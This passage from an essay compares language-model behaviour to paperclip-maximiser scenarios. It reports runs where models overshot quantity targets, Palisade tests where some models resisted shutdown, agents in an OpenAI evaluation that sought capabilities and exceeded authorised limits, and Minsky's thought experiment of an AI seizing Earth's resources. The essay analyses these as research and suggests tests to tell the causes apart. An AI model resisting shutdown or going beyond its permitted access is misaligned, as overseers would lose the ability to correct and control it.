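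Both models could usually manage a single quantity. With two, they often began well and then pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 at a time. The second quantity finished almost 11,000 units above its target. The conversation was still well within the length the model could handle, so the model had not run out of memory.

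Another test rewarded models for collecting two goods, with each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. They could collect at most ten units per step of the two goods combined. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by collecting both, but from step 11 it collected only the first good, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If the reward for each good had been the square root of the amount, an even split of 615 each would have scored about 10 per cent more. An explicit hint to balance the goods improved performance considerably but did not prevent every failure.

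Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these runs to a paperclip maximiser. The growing numbers look similar, but the models were not competently maximising the reward, since every unit beyond the target reduced it. The surplus had no other use, so it was not an instrumental goal. The models were also not following the task, which set limits or rewarded balance. Imitation of AI stories is hard to rule out, but a list of numbers is unlikely to prompt a model to play a rogue AI.

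The remaining explanations are habits, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest two. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to treat more as better when they are confused, or a model may start to copy the pattern of its own recent moves, following 15, 20, 25 with 30. Researchers could test which it is by interrupting a failing run and replacing the model's earlier moves with balanced ones, without changing the current quantities. If the model recovered, copying was probably the cause, but if it went back to piling up one quantity, a habit from training would be more likely.

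### Survival and resources

In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models resisted a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. How often they resisted depended heavily on how clearly their instructions told them to allow the shutdown, which suggests that they were partly weighing one instruction against another. The resistance could also come from training that rewards finished tasks, or from stories in which AIs fight for survival. A useful variation would be to tell the model that an identical copy will finish the work. If a model resists only so that the task gets done, this would remove its reason to resist, but a model acting out a story about survival might still do so.

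In July 2026, many agents in an OpenAI evaluation went beyond their assigned tasks. According to investigators from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR, the agents sought capabilities that they thought would be broadly useful to their group. This result fits Bostrom's account best of those here, because the agents valued capabilities before they had a particular use for them. But the tasks were very hard, and training may have rewarded persistence on hard tasks. A demanding prompt and stories about groups of AIs could also have contributed. OpenAI could compare these explanations by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from different stages of training, under both demanding and relaxed instructions.

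OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a later test, based on the incident, of whether models stay within their authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, exceeded them 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A hard task therefore does not lead every capable model to seek more than it is permitted to use. But a model that has learnt to stay within its limits in situations like those tested may not do so in others.

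### Minsky's example and the actual proof

Long before any of these tests, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included the example in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom's AI that converts the Solar System into computing hardware is a later variation of this idea.

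An AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's community certified it the next day, and a version posted five days after the first needed only 76,000 lines.

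Minsky's example assumed a problem too hard for the available computers, but the real task did not need a planet's worth of computers. An AI whose only goal was the proof would have had no reason to seize the Earth if it expected an ordinary data centre to be enough.

Claude's part in the project is weak evidence about how a maximiser would behave, because Claude was working with a mathematician on a limited task and several explanations fit the outcome. Claude may simply have followed the request, as its training encouraged. It may have taken the role of a helpful research assistant, a familiar character in stories about AI. Even an AI with an instrumental interest in computing power might have asked for no more if it already had enough. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could offer a model far more computing power after it has found a proof, and record whether it accepts and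 how it uses the extra power.

Minsky's AI might still seek more computers after proving the Riemann hypothesis. If its goal were to be as certain as possible of the answer, it could keep checking the proof, like the AI with a quota of paperclips. If its goal were to prove as many theorems as possible, there would always be another to prove, and more computers would nearly always help.
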